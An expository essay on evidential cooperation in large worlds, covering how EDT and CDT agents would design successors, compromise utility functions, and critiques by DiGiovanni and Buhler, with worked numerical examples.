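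The updateless agent and Alice use the same beliefs but compare different payoffs. The updateless agent compares $4 with nothing, because refusing would be evidence that its twin had refused too. Alice compares $4 with $5, because her deploying defect-bot is no evidence about Bob's side.

Alice might still be pleased to learn that her successor had paid. Suppose she can't work out whether updateless agents pay in this game, and thinks there's a 50% chance that they do. Once she has deployed one, she expects $2. Learning that it had paid would raise this to $4, since Bob's successor would then pay too if it was updateless. But she would have expected $2.50 if she had deployed defect-bot instead. So an agent can regard its later self's generosity as good news about distant agents and still, given the choice, prefer a later self that isn't generous.

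Alice's decision would change if her own choice were correlated strongly enough with Bob's. Suppose her deploying the updateless agent is evidence that raises the probability of Bob deploying one by *d*. She then gains $10*d* in expectation for the $1 that her successor pays, so she should deploy it if *d* is more than 10 percentage points. Finnveden adds that the updateless agent would also be much better if each side could see what the other had deployed, but he assumes they can't.

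The example shows why an EDT agent might not turn itself into an updateless EDT agent, even though both prefer to settle matters before the news arrives. An updateless successor considers what its own act indicates, judged by its parent's original beliefs, whereas the parent considers what its choice of successor indicates. Similarly, in the two-gift case, the instruction to the bank provided evidence about the counterpart only if the decision to give that instruction did.

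Finnveden only suspects that the result generalises. Part of it seems secure, because it follows from how EDT evaluates options. If Alice knows what each possible successor would do, she compares them by what choosing each one would cause or indicate, and correlations that hold only for the successor's choices don't affect that comparison. It is much less clear what kind of agent she should build when she can't foresee the situations it will meet.

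### Whom the successor should help

Influence can be one-way. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol facing inwards in a circle, with Bob on Alice's left and Carol on her right. Each can pay to send money to the person on their right, after learning whether that person paid. (He otherwise rules out observing others' choices, but allows it here to show how one-way influence could arise.) Alice has seen what Carol did, so her own choice gives her little further evidence about Carol's. But she hasn't seen what Bob did, so her choice is still evidence about his.

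In a second example, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to one of the others, or $2 to send $3 to both. Each believes they have an influence of 0.5 on one of the others and none on the third: Alice on Bob, Bob on Carol, and Carol on Alice.

Alice does better to send money to Carol, who can influence her, than to Bob, whom she can influence. If she sends money to Carol, that is evidence that Bob also sends money to the person who can influence him, who is Alice. This is worth 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 to her and costs $1. If she sends money to Bob instead, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, whom he can influence, and Alice gains nothing from that. The same reasoning applies to Bob and Carol, so each of them helps the person who can influence them.

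If nobody believes they can influence an agent, others probably have no acausal reason to help that agent as a way of influencing it. There is also no point in helping an agent that doesn't believe it can influence the helper. Finnveden thinks such arrangements also need a closed circle of agents, each able to influence the next, or an infinite line of them. He expects the pattern to hold in larger groups but works it out only for three.

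When an agent (the parent) chooses a successor, the successor should help those who judge that they could influence the *parent's* choice. If influence is equal in both directions, these are the same agents that the parent could influence.

### What the successor should find out

The parent may not know who these agents are, and it would want its successor to investigate. In the three-person game, Finnveden adds three buttons that cost $0.10 each to press. One reveals whether Alice's influence on Bob is complete or zero, with a 50% chance of each, so the average is still 0.5. The other two do the same for Bob's influence on Carol and Carol's on Alice. The three results are independent, and everyone commits in advance to a policy for pressing buttons and sending money.

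| Alice's policy | Expected cost | Expected receipts from Bob | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send money to Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send it only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Send it only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Alice pays Carol only because she hopes to influence Bob, but she can lose by first checking whether she can influence him. If Bob adopts the corresponding policy, he pays Alice only if he can influence Carol, and half the time he can't. Alice then loses more in payments from Bob than she saves by sometimes not paying Carol.

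Checking whether Carol can influence Alice works better. Bob's corresponding policy is to pay Alice only if she can influence him, so he only needs to find out whether she can. Alice loses nothing under this policy, because if she can't influence him, her own policy wouldn't have affected her estimate of what he does.

Finnveden calls the conclusion wild and says it still puzzles him. He is somewhat reassured that the advice matches common sense when everyone is in the same position. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and their influence on each other is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. Paying is worth $0.50 if the influence is 0.5 and −$0.70 if it is 0.1, so always paying loses $0.10 on average. Checking first, and paying only if the influence is 0.5, gains $0.25 on average, minus the cost of checking.

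The evidence might be a fact about the world, such as whether Bob runs an algorithm like Alice's, or the result of further thought. Alice could know both algorithms completely and still be unsure how correlated she should consider their choices. Finnveden warns that this uncertainty may be logical or even philosophical, and that ordinary probability theory handles it badly.

An ordinary EDT agent that can't design its successor has less reason to investigate. If a button reveals only who could influence Monday's self, Friday's self won't act on the answer. If it reveals only who can influence Friday's self, Monday's self doesn't want Friday's self to act on it. Finnveden thinks Monday's self will mostly want information that bears on both selves.

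### Evidence the successor must ignore

The successor knows what its parent chose, which the parent didn't know while it was deciding. If the successor uses this knowledge to estimate who could influence the parent, every estimate is zero.

Suppose Alice has built a successor that helps Carol, and the successor wants to know how much influence Carol had on that decision. It should start from Carol's probabilities and calculate

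P(Alice builds the helper | Carol helps) − P(Alice builds the helper | Carol doesn't help).

If the successor also conditions on the fact that Alice built the helper, both probabilities become 1. If she had built something else, both would be 0. The difference is zero either way, however alike Alice and Carol are. A successor that reasoned like this would conclude that nobody could have influenced its parent and would stop helping anyone. If Alice could foresee that, she would have no reason to expect similar successors elsewhere to help her.

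The calculation in the other direction fails as well. To work out how much influence Alice had on Bob, the successor has to compare the probability of what Bob does given that she built the helper with its probability given that she didn't. Once the successor knows that she built the helper, the second probability is undefined because it is conditional on something with probability zero. An agent's memory of an earlier gift weakened the evidence from its next gift, but this problem arises even if the successor knows nothing else about its parent.

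The successor must also ignore what the effects of the parent's choice reveal about that choice. These effects include the successor's own source code, which shows what the parent decided to build.

Finnveden thinks that, given his assumption, the successor can safely use everything else. He has a proof that such evidence doesn't change Carol's influence on average. Write x for Carol helping, y for Carol not helping, and x′ for Alice's corresponding choice. If the successor learns the value of some evidence *e*, Carol's average influence afterwards is

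Σ P(*e*) × [P(x′ | x, *e*) − P(x′ | y, *e*)],

where the sum runs over the possible values of *e*. Her influence before was

Σ [P(*e* | x) × P(x′ | x, *e*) − P(*e* | y) × P(x′ | y, *e*)].

The two are equal if Carol's act is no evidence about *e*, because P(*e* | x) and P(*e* | y) then both equal P(*e*). The assumption that nobody observes or predicts another's choice guarantees that her act is no evidence about *e*. Evidence of this kind can show that Carol had more or less influence than the parent thought, so it affects when the successor helps her. But it can't be expected in advance to reduce her influence, whereas learning the parent's choice can.

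The two-type model illustrates the result and how much depends on the assumption. In this example, the counterpart has a 75% chance of sharing the agent's type and otherwise has the opposite type, so its influence on the agent's gift is 0.32. Once the successor learns whether the types match, the influence becomes 0.64 if they do and −0.64 if they don't. The average, weighted by the chance of each case, is still 0.32 because a match is equally likely whatever the counterpart does.

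Suppose the two certainly share a type, which makes the influence 0.64, and the successor learns which type it is. The influence then drops to zero, whichever type it is, because once the type is known, neither choice is further evidence about the other. The agent's choice didn't cause its type, so a ban on using the choice and its effects wouldn't exclude this evidence. Finnveden's assumption does exclude it, because the counterpart's choice is evidence of the type they share. A real successor may well discover facts like this about itself, and it would then need another rule for deciding whether to use them.

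The proof covers only the average influence. It doesn't show that a successor using the evidence would always do what its parent wanted, and Finnveden describes the wider claim about safe evidence as a guess. He is also unsure what algorithm the successor should run. Another problem is that a successor may learn too much about its bargaining position. If Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power, both may benefit from an arrangement in which whoever gains it helps the other. A successor that already knows it has the power may see no reason to take part. Finnveden doesn't expect this to be very hard to solve, but he has no neat solution.

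### The successor of a causal decision theorist

A parent that follows CDT would also want to replace itself, but it would choose a different successor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a program that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

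Suppose the program can rewrite itself before anyone copies it. CDT then recommends a change that will make it cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If the program can first rewrite itself only after the copying, CDT recommends that it stay as it is. Its goals are the same as before, but a change would no longer affect the other copy, so the program would only be giving up the chance to defect.

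Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the successor would keep judging its acts by what could be caused from the moment of the change. It would do well in problems like Newcomb's that begin after that moment, but badly in those that began earlier. In Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an online explanation of the idea, the successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor, but both boxes if the predictor examined the parent and worked out what successor it would build. The choice depends on whether the parent's decision could affect the information behind the prediction, not on when the prediction was made. Any agents the successor builds keep the moment of the original change as their cut-off.

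This leaves the agent open to a kind of blackmail. Suppose a researcher obtains a wealthy program's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the program will pay. Before the researcher decides, the program can rewrite itself so that it would always refuse.

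Changing itself to refuse in every such case would protect the program, because the researcher could predict the change from the original code. But CDT recommends against the change, because the researcher's model comes from the old code, which nothing the program does now can affect. If the researcher is going to release the virus anyway, a program that refuses loses $150 million and one that pays loses $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a program certain it would face the blackmail might pay $49 million to avoid the change.

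They add that EDT is unstable for similar reasons but don't work out an example. An EDT parent would have a different cut-off, because it can count evidence about things it can no longer affect. If the program hasn't yet learned whether the researcher will release the virus, making the change could be good evidence that the model based on its old code makes it too. EDT would then favour the change. Once the virus is out, this evidence is no longer useful, and EDT recommends paying. Finnveden's results don't settle such cases, because the researcher is a predictor.

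In the two-gift case, a CDT parent never wants its successor to give, but an EDT parent wants it to if deciding to build a successor that gives is strong enough evidence about the counterpart.

### What a common ancestor would want

Alice deployed defect-bot because she was choosing for her side alone. Someone choosing for both sides would have deployed two updateless agents, leaving each side $9 better off than two defect-bots would.

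*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) makes a similar point about an imaginary brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with each other. CDT recommends that an agent refuse the brand. But Armstrong argues that if the agents had a common ancestor, that ancestor would want all of them to take every such brand they could get.

The ancestor can want this for purely causal reasons, because its decision affects all its descendants. This was true of the program before anyone copied it, and it is true of Barnett's professor, who writes one algorithm on the whiteboard for two students to build. Alice has no such causal reason, because nothing she decides affects Bob's side. What an ancestor would have wanted gives her a reason only if she cares about the ancestor's aims or if her choice is evidence about Bob's choice. Distant counterparts may have no common ancestor,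 so she could be deferring to the wishes of someone who never existed.

Armstrong suggests that agents could get the same benefits without an ancestor, through what he calls a self-confirming linking. A linking restricts the combinations of choices that two agents could make. It is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, so they do choose alike. If they believe they will choose differently, both defect, and the belief turns out false. Armstrong doesn't claim that rational agents must adopt such linkings. Agents who differ may disagree about how to divide the gains, a problem he leaves unsolved.

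Alice and Bob could adopt a linking, here the belief that they will both deploy the same kind of successor. Each would then compare $9 with nothing and deploy the updateless agent, which would make the belief true. But Armstrong points out that the causal decision theorist's belief that the players choose independently can also be seen as a self-confirming linking. If Alice and Bob both start with that belief, both deploy defect-bot, and neither later sees any evidence that they were wrong.

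## Does choosing to serve others' values commit the agent at other times?

When the later self gives to a counterpart, it may be following the policy the agent already had on Monday. Or it may have come to share the counterpart's values during the week, or learnt something that made the gift look worthwhile. The gift is evidence of the policy behind Monday's decision only if the first explanation is correct.

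### Old policy or new values

In the numerical model, an agent that has forgotten Monday and gives on Friday should become 90% sure that it is a giving type. That figure assumes that types last all week. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the agent's values change by Friday, and that after the change both types give with a probability of 0.9. An agent that was a withholding type on Monday then gives on Friday half the time, so the gift makes the agent only 64% sure that it was a giving type on Monday. If the agent knows that the change has happened, it stays at 50%, because both types give equally often after the change.

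The counterpart shares the type the agent had on Monday and hasn't been through the change. The less Friday's gift reveals about that type, the weaker it is as evidence about the counterpart's choice.

| What the agent believes about its values | Chance it was a giving type, if it gives | Chance if it withholds | Worth of the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have not changed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.92 |
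| There is an even chance that they changed | 0.64 | 0.17 | 1.14 |
| They have changed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the middle row, withholding is stronger evidence than giving. A generous policy or a recent change in values would explain a gift, but neither would explain a refusal. The gift raises from 50% to 64% the chance that the agent's values have changed. If the agent then finds an old diary proving that its values have not changed, it can go back to being 90% sure that it was a giving type.

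An agent's old policy can also cause its values to change. The agent might decide on Monday to spend the week among people who hold the counterpart's values, hoping to pick up their concerns. If only giving types do this, then an agent that acquired its values this way must have been a giving type, even though on Friday it gives because it now likes what the gift achieves. The gift may not be a sacrifice by its new standards. So the agent needs to know both whether its values changed and why.

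If the agent gives on Friday because of an argument for ECL that it read on Wednesday, the gift is only weak evidence about Monday's decision, which didn't depend on that argument. The gift is better evidence about the decisions of counterparts that have also read the argument.

### One sum for every cooperator

ECL, in the form that Oesterheld defends, asks for more than an occasional gift. He argues that a cooperator should in effect adopt a new utility function, meaning a new scale for ranking outcomes. It is a weighted sum of the utility functions of everyone who cooperates in this way:

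U(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ × uᵢ(o),

where uᵢ(o) is the utility of outcome *o* according to the *i*-th cooperator and wᵢ is the weight that cooperator receives. Agents with the same decision algorithm should all use the same sum. Its weights should be such that, if every cooperator adopts it, they all gain equally from the compromise.

Suppose each gift in the two-gift case is worth 3 by the counterpart's values and is a loss of 1 by the agent's own, and the two parties have equal weights. Each gift then adds 3 − 1 = 2 to the sum, so an agent that has adopted the sum gives on both days. If Friday's gift were a loss of 4 instead of 1, withholding it would give the higher sum. An agent that gave on Monday and withheld on Friday could therefore have followed the compromise on both days.

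Choosing the weights is difficult because different agents' utilities have no natural common unit. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* describes one method, variance normalisation, which measures gains for each set of values relative to how much is usually at stake for it. This compensates values that are hard to benefit. If the stakes for one set of values are typically ten times as large as for another, a gain of 10 for the first counts about as much as a gain of 1 for the second. A rare chance to benefit hard-to-help values can then outweigh a larger gain for popular ones.

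Nobody could calculate such a sum before every decision, so the Center on Long-Term Risk post recommends simpler rules, such as helping other cooperators' values when the benefit is large and the sacrifice is small, and not harming them for small gains. Two agents with the same aim may follow these rules in different ways because they have different skills and opportunities. One may do research that many value systems favour, while the other may help a value system that few others are able to help.

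"Adopting the sum" could also mean adopting either a particular set of weights or a method for calculating them. Suppose the agent gives its own values and the counterpart's equal weight on Monday, because it thinks they are equally common among cooperators. By Friday it has learnt that the counterpart's values are much more common. If it recalculates the weights by the same method, it will make larger sacrifices on Friday than it would have made on Monday, even though its policy is no more generous.

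An updateless compromise avoids this by setting the terms from a standpoint before the agents know such facts about themselves. Suppose the agent and its counterpart are equally likely to be the one that has the means to help the other. Helping costs 1 and brings the other 3. Before they know who has the means, a shared rule that whoever can help does so is worth

½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1

to each of them. Once the agent learns that it is the one who can help, it can only lose by following the rule. Oesterheld describes the general pattern in the phrase "lack of knowledge is evidential power". In his postcard story the damaging knowledge was about the other participants, and here it is about the agent's own position. An updateless agent would follow the rule anyway.

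### Does one gift show a lasting commitment?

An agent that gives once may not have adopted the sum of the agents' values as its goal. It may have followed a simple rule about small favours, worked out that this particular gift was good evidence about its counterpart, or just been kind.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has permanently adopted the sum, and that otherwise it judges each gift separately. If the sum recommends an inexpensive gift that an agent judging separately would also make 90% of the time, making it raises the chance that the agent has adopted the sum only to 11%. If the sum instead recommends a gift that such an agent would make only 5% of the time, making it raises the chance from 10% to 69%.

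Gifts of the second kind include those an agent makes after it knows what its counterpart chose. An agent that judges each act separately has little reason to make such gifts, so they are the best evidence of a commitment. They are also the gifts that a change of values would most easily explain, so an observer still has to rule out that the agent simply likes the counterpart's values now.

Critics of ECL raise a related problem about what the later self knows. Suppose it decides to do something that benefits a broad range of values much more than its own. It may know that it decided this by thinking about the case at hand, without maximising any compromise sum. These critics argue that its choice is then evidence about others who face a similar concrete choice, but not about whether its earlier self had made a general commitment, because its knowledge of how it decided screens off the act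 from that commitment.

This argument is sound if the later self knows its reasons that well. But the gift would also be weak evidence if the later self knew it gave because it had adopted the sum on Monday. It would already know about Monday's commitment, and would learn from the gift only that it was still keeping that commitment. The act is most informative when the agent doesn't yet know whether it will keep to the sum, for example because a gift has turned out to cost more than it expected.

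On Monday, an agent may expect to give on Friday without knowing why it will. The expected gift is still evidence about the agent's policy on Monday, but weaker evidence if the agent learns that it will decide from scratch on Friday. Giving on one day doesn't bind the agent on the other unless the gift affects what the agent does later, for instance by forming a habit.

### Leaving cooperation to a later self

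An agent that doesn't know what its counterparts value might prefer to keep its resources and let a wiser later self cooperate. Supporters of ECL partly agree. Oesterheld thinks our descendants will be smarter than we are and better at finding ways to benefit cooperators elsewhere, so ensuring that they cooperate is one of the most useful things we can do. Other supporters advise leaving the details to the future and, in the meantime, doing things that benefit many kinds of values without giving up much of what they value themselves.

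But waiting may reduce the agent's influence. As it learns more about its counterparts, its own choice becomes weaker evidence about theirs. And if distant superintelligences already know everything about us, they can treat our actions as fixed, so from their point of view there is nothing left to influence. For these reasons, some supporters think an agent may have to make certain commitments early to get the full benefit of ECL. Their argument resembles the case for updateless choice.

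An agent can commit to some later choices without deciding all of them in advance. Suppose its evidential influence on the counterpart is 0.5 on Monday and will be 0.2 by Friday. The counterpart's choice is worth 3 to the agent, and giving a gift means giving up 1. If the agent waits until Friday to decide, the gift will be worth only 0.6, so the agent won't give it. If the agent can commit on Monday to giving on Friday, and Monday's influence applies to the decision to commit, the commitment is worth 1.5.

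Now suppose that half of all such gifts, including the counterpart's, turn out to be useless to the recipient, and that each giver finds out on Thursday whether its own gift would be useful. A commitment to give regardless still costs 1, but brings only

0.5 × 3 × ½ = 0.75.

If the agent commits to giving only when the gift would be useful, it loses ½ on average and also gains 0.75, assuming that the counterpart follows the corresponding rule. So the agent does best to settle the rule on Monday and let its later self find out how to apply it.

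Under such a rule, the later self should use some of what it learns and ignore some of it. It should use information about whether a gift will help the recipient, because this makes the rule more efficient. Learning what the counterpart has chosen would remove the evidential reason to give, but the rule is supposed to hold anyway. In a result on successors, Finnveden similarly distinguishes what a successor should use from what it should ignore.

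Supporters of early action are mostly concerned about artificial intelligence. Humanity might build a misaligned AI, or the people in charge of an aligned one might not want it to consider ECL, and then nobody could make up for earlier neglect. This is a reason to act soon only if views about decision theory don't converge. If future people or AI systems would reach the same conclusions whatever we do now, we lose much less by waiting. Acting early may also take effort away from aligning AI. One alternative is to make AI systems good at philosophy and let them settle decision theory before they make consequential decisions.

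### Trying to cooperate later

Some of these supporters deny that working towards later cooperation is the same as postponing it. An agent that works now to make its successors cooperate is already doing something that similar agents elsewhere may do too. Not all of these agents will succeed, but all can benefit from those that do.

Suppose 1,000 distant civilizations are in a position like ours, and our trying to make later cooperation happen is evidence that raises our estimate of each one's chance of trying by 10 percentage points. We should then expect 100 more of them to try. If a quarter of those attempts succeed, 25 more civilizations end up cooperating. Our own attempt may fail, and that failure may be evidence that the others are less likely to succeed. But we choose only whether to try, and trying is still evidence that more civilizations will cooperate.

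This works only if the effort is genuine. Making a token effort with a 1% chance of success gives us evidence of 100 more token efforts elsewhere, but we should expect only one of them to succeed. The same supporters accept this condition and add that effort comes in degrees, so civilizations don't divide neatly into those that tried and those that didn't.

In ordinary cooperation, people respond to what they can see, so someone can sometimes gain by seeming more helpful than he is. Distant counterparts can't observe the agent, so it gains nothing by trying to impress them. Its evidence about them comes from what it actually does, even if it tells itself it is doing something else. Oesterheld discusses half-heartedness, along with cheating and signalling, as ways superrational cooperation differs from ordinary cooperation.

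People can also be wrong about which rule they follow. The Center on Long-Term Risk post calls this "superrationalizing" and illustrates it with two imaginary value systems. Straightforwardists have priorities that most cooperators share, so they benefit if everyone thinks crudely and supports whatever is popular. Complicatedists have unusual priorities, so they benefit if everyone takes great care not to overlook minorities. Each group may regard its own approach as a fair rule for all. But the Straightforwardists are tempted to think crudely because it benefits them, and other cooperators don't share that reason. The rule they are really following may be closer to "cooperate in the way that suits my own values", and they should then expect others to follow that rule too.

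The Complicatedists can make a different mistake. Suppose they support a popular project that is slightly bad by their own values, expecting that equally conscientious agents elsewhere will look after Complicatedist values. Their reasoning works only if they are conscientious themselves. If they chose the project hastily, they have evidence that their counterparts choose hastily too, so they may have accepted a loss without getting anything in return.

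An agent that leaves cooperation to its later self is especially at risk of being half-hearted, because resolving on Monday to be generous on Friday takes no sacrifice on Monday. If the agent usually abandons such resolutions, making another is evidence that similar agents elsewhere also make resolutions and abandon them. Whether the resolution is part of a policy that helps others depends on whether the agent has good grounds on Monday to expect that it will give on Friday.

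### Do agents with different values decide alike?

The agent benefits from any of this only if its decisions are evidence about agents whose values differ from its own. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that this evidence is strong enough, at least for humans and early AIs and probably for advanced superintelligences too. He sketches a model of decision-making in which an agent's choices plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't. In a later forum comment, he writes that his case basically holds up, though he doesn't consider it especially important.

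Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* makes a similar case. He wrote these notes in 2023 and now regards them as superseded by DiGiovanni's. Buhler accepts that people should, in theory, take part in ECL, but he doubts that it should change what they do. To act on it, an agent needs correlated counterparts with different values, and must know what those values are and how common each is among them. Without that knowledge, he thinks the agent should assume by default that the best compromise is to do what it would have done anyway.

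He says that one agent's choice is evidence about another's only if both accept compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways, and have met compatible evidence. People who discuss ECL tend to concentrate on the first condition. But humans are unstable thinkers, and the same fact may affect someone differently depending on her mood or who tells her about it. If such small differences can change the outcome, agents that still decide alike probably have much else in common, including their values.

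Buhler compares this with biology. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common origin. Unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features independently, but this is rarer. Likewise, he expects that most agents that decide alike developed in similar ways, which would also have given them similar values. The few counterparts with different values would be an odd selection, and an agent would have to trace an enormous number of small influences to find out what they want.

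Buhler's argument also applies to a single agent over time. He writes that even a barely different past or future version of himself may not be correlated with him. If so, Friday's gift is weak evidence about Monday's decision even when no counterpart is involved. If decisions go together with values in the way DiGiovanni suggests, an agent whose values changed during the week will also reason less like its earlier self. The change in values could also explain the gift.

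Buhler's case depends partly on treating correlation as all or nothing, which he does for simplicity. If correlation comes in degrees, a different mood usually weakens it without eliminating it. Agents who are each only slightly correlated with us could then still matter together, if there are enough of them. Buhler allows that the gains could be fairly large if there are enormously many counterparts, even if very few of them have different values, though he suspects there are considerations on the other side.

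One such consideration is that an agent's cooperation is also evidence about agents who share its values. Suppose the agent cares about what happens everywhere, and its choice is evidence about a million agents who share its values and a million who don't. If it cooperates, it should raise its probability that each agent cooperates by 0.5 in the first group and 0.01 in the second. It should therefore expect 500,000 more cooperators who share its values and 10,000 more who don't. Each of the 500,000 gives up 1 unit of what the agent values. If each of the 10,000 produces 3 units, cooperating loses about 470,000 units overall. If each produces 100, it gains about 500,000.

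Multiplying the number of agents in both groups by a billion would change neither conclusion. Cooperation is worthwhile here only if each counterpart with different values contributes more than 50 for every 1 that the agent gives up. So if DiGiovanni's claim is right, modest exchanges might not be worthwhile even in an infinite universe, but exchanges in which each side gives up very little to help the other enormously still would be. Supporters of ECL usually have the second kind in mind. How common such opportunities are is a factual question, so it can't be settled with the decision theory.

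The Center on Long-Term Risk post suggests that an agent could get around part of the knowledge problem by mostly helping the other value systems it already knows well. If its counterparts follow the same rule, civilizations with completely alien values will also help the value systems they know, so nobody has to work out what distant civilizations want. Buhler would ask why we should expect the counterparts to follow that rule.

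### A commitment that others would recognise

Agents in different places rarely have matching options. Suppose one agent can pay $1 to send another $10, and the second can send the first any amount, at a cost of $1 for each dollar sent. No amount is obviously equivalent to paying the $1. The two agents may also disagree about what counts as doing nothing.

Supporters of ECL reply that the agents can correlate on a more general decision, namely to commit from now on to benefiting the combined values of the agents they cooperate with. They think this commitment is natural enough to occur to many different agents, that agents can really make it, and that agents are in fairly similar positions when they consider it. If so, it hardly matters that they will later carry it out differently.

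Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* relies on a similar idea. It counts thinking a particular thought or deciding to use a certain algorithm as an action. One agent's donation may have no counterpart in another's life, but if an argument persuades an agent to become more inclined to help other value systems, it is easier to identify the corresponding decision in another agent's situation. The Center on Long-Term Risk post likewise argues that whether two situations are similar depends on how abstractly the agents think about them. It lists many differences that could still make situations dissimilar, such as differences in how much people know about other value systems and how much they have already invested in their own projects.

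The critics are more doubtful that an agent can simply make such a commitment. Sincerely intending to do something doesn't make one's future self do it. DiGiovanni asks why someone who endorses updateless decision theory should expect a future self to honour the commitment when, from its own perspective at the time, it would do better not to. He doesn't see an independent reason to accept rules that require an agent to stay consistent over time. A resolute chooser would carry out the plan because she had adopted it, but that helps only agents who are already resolute.

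An agent could instead take practical steps, such as joining communities with different values in the hope of coming to share them. But the more specific the steps, the less likely distant agents are to face the same decision, and the steps may fall well short of the full commitment. They may also be hard to undo. The argument for ECL is complicated, and an agent that changed its values because of it might later find a mistake in it and no longer care. An ideal agent could arrange to recover its old values if that happened, but humans mostly can't.

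Buhler quotes a related warning from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who suspects that present attempts to act on ideas like these will look very misguided in hindsight, even if the underlying decision theory is right. Carlsmith is concerned that an intervention can look good at one step in a chain of reasoning and bad at the next. An agent at an early step therefore has a reason to avoid permanent commitments, but this conflicts with the worry that its influence will shrink as it learns more.

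Agents elsewhere can therefore easily share the general commitment, but it is hard to keep. The practical steps are more likely to work, though harder for those agents to match. This is less of a problem for an agent whose later selves usually act on its earlier conclusions, because the general decision may be enough. A record of keeping to plans that required sacrifice would be better evidence of this than how strongly the agent feels committed on Monday. Without such a record, Friday's gift would be one of the first signs that the commitment was real, but Monday's self has to decide before seeing it.
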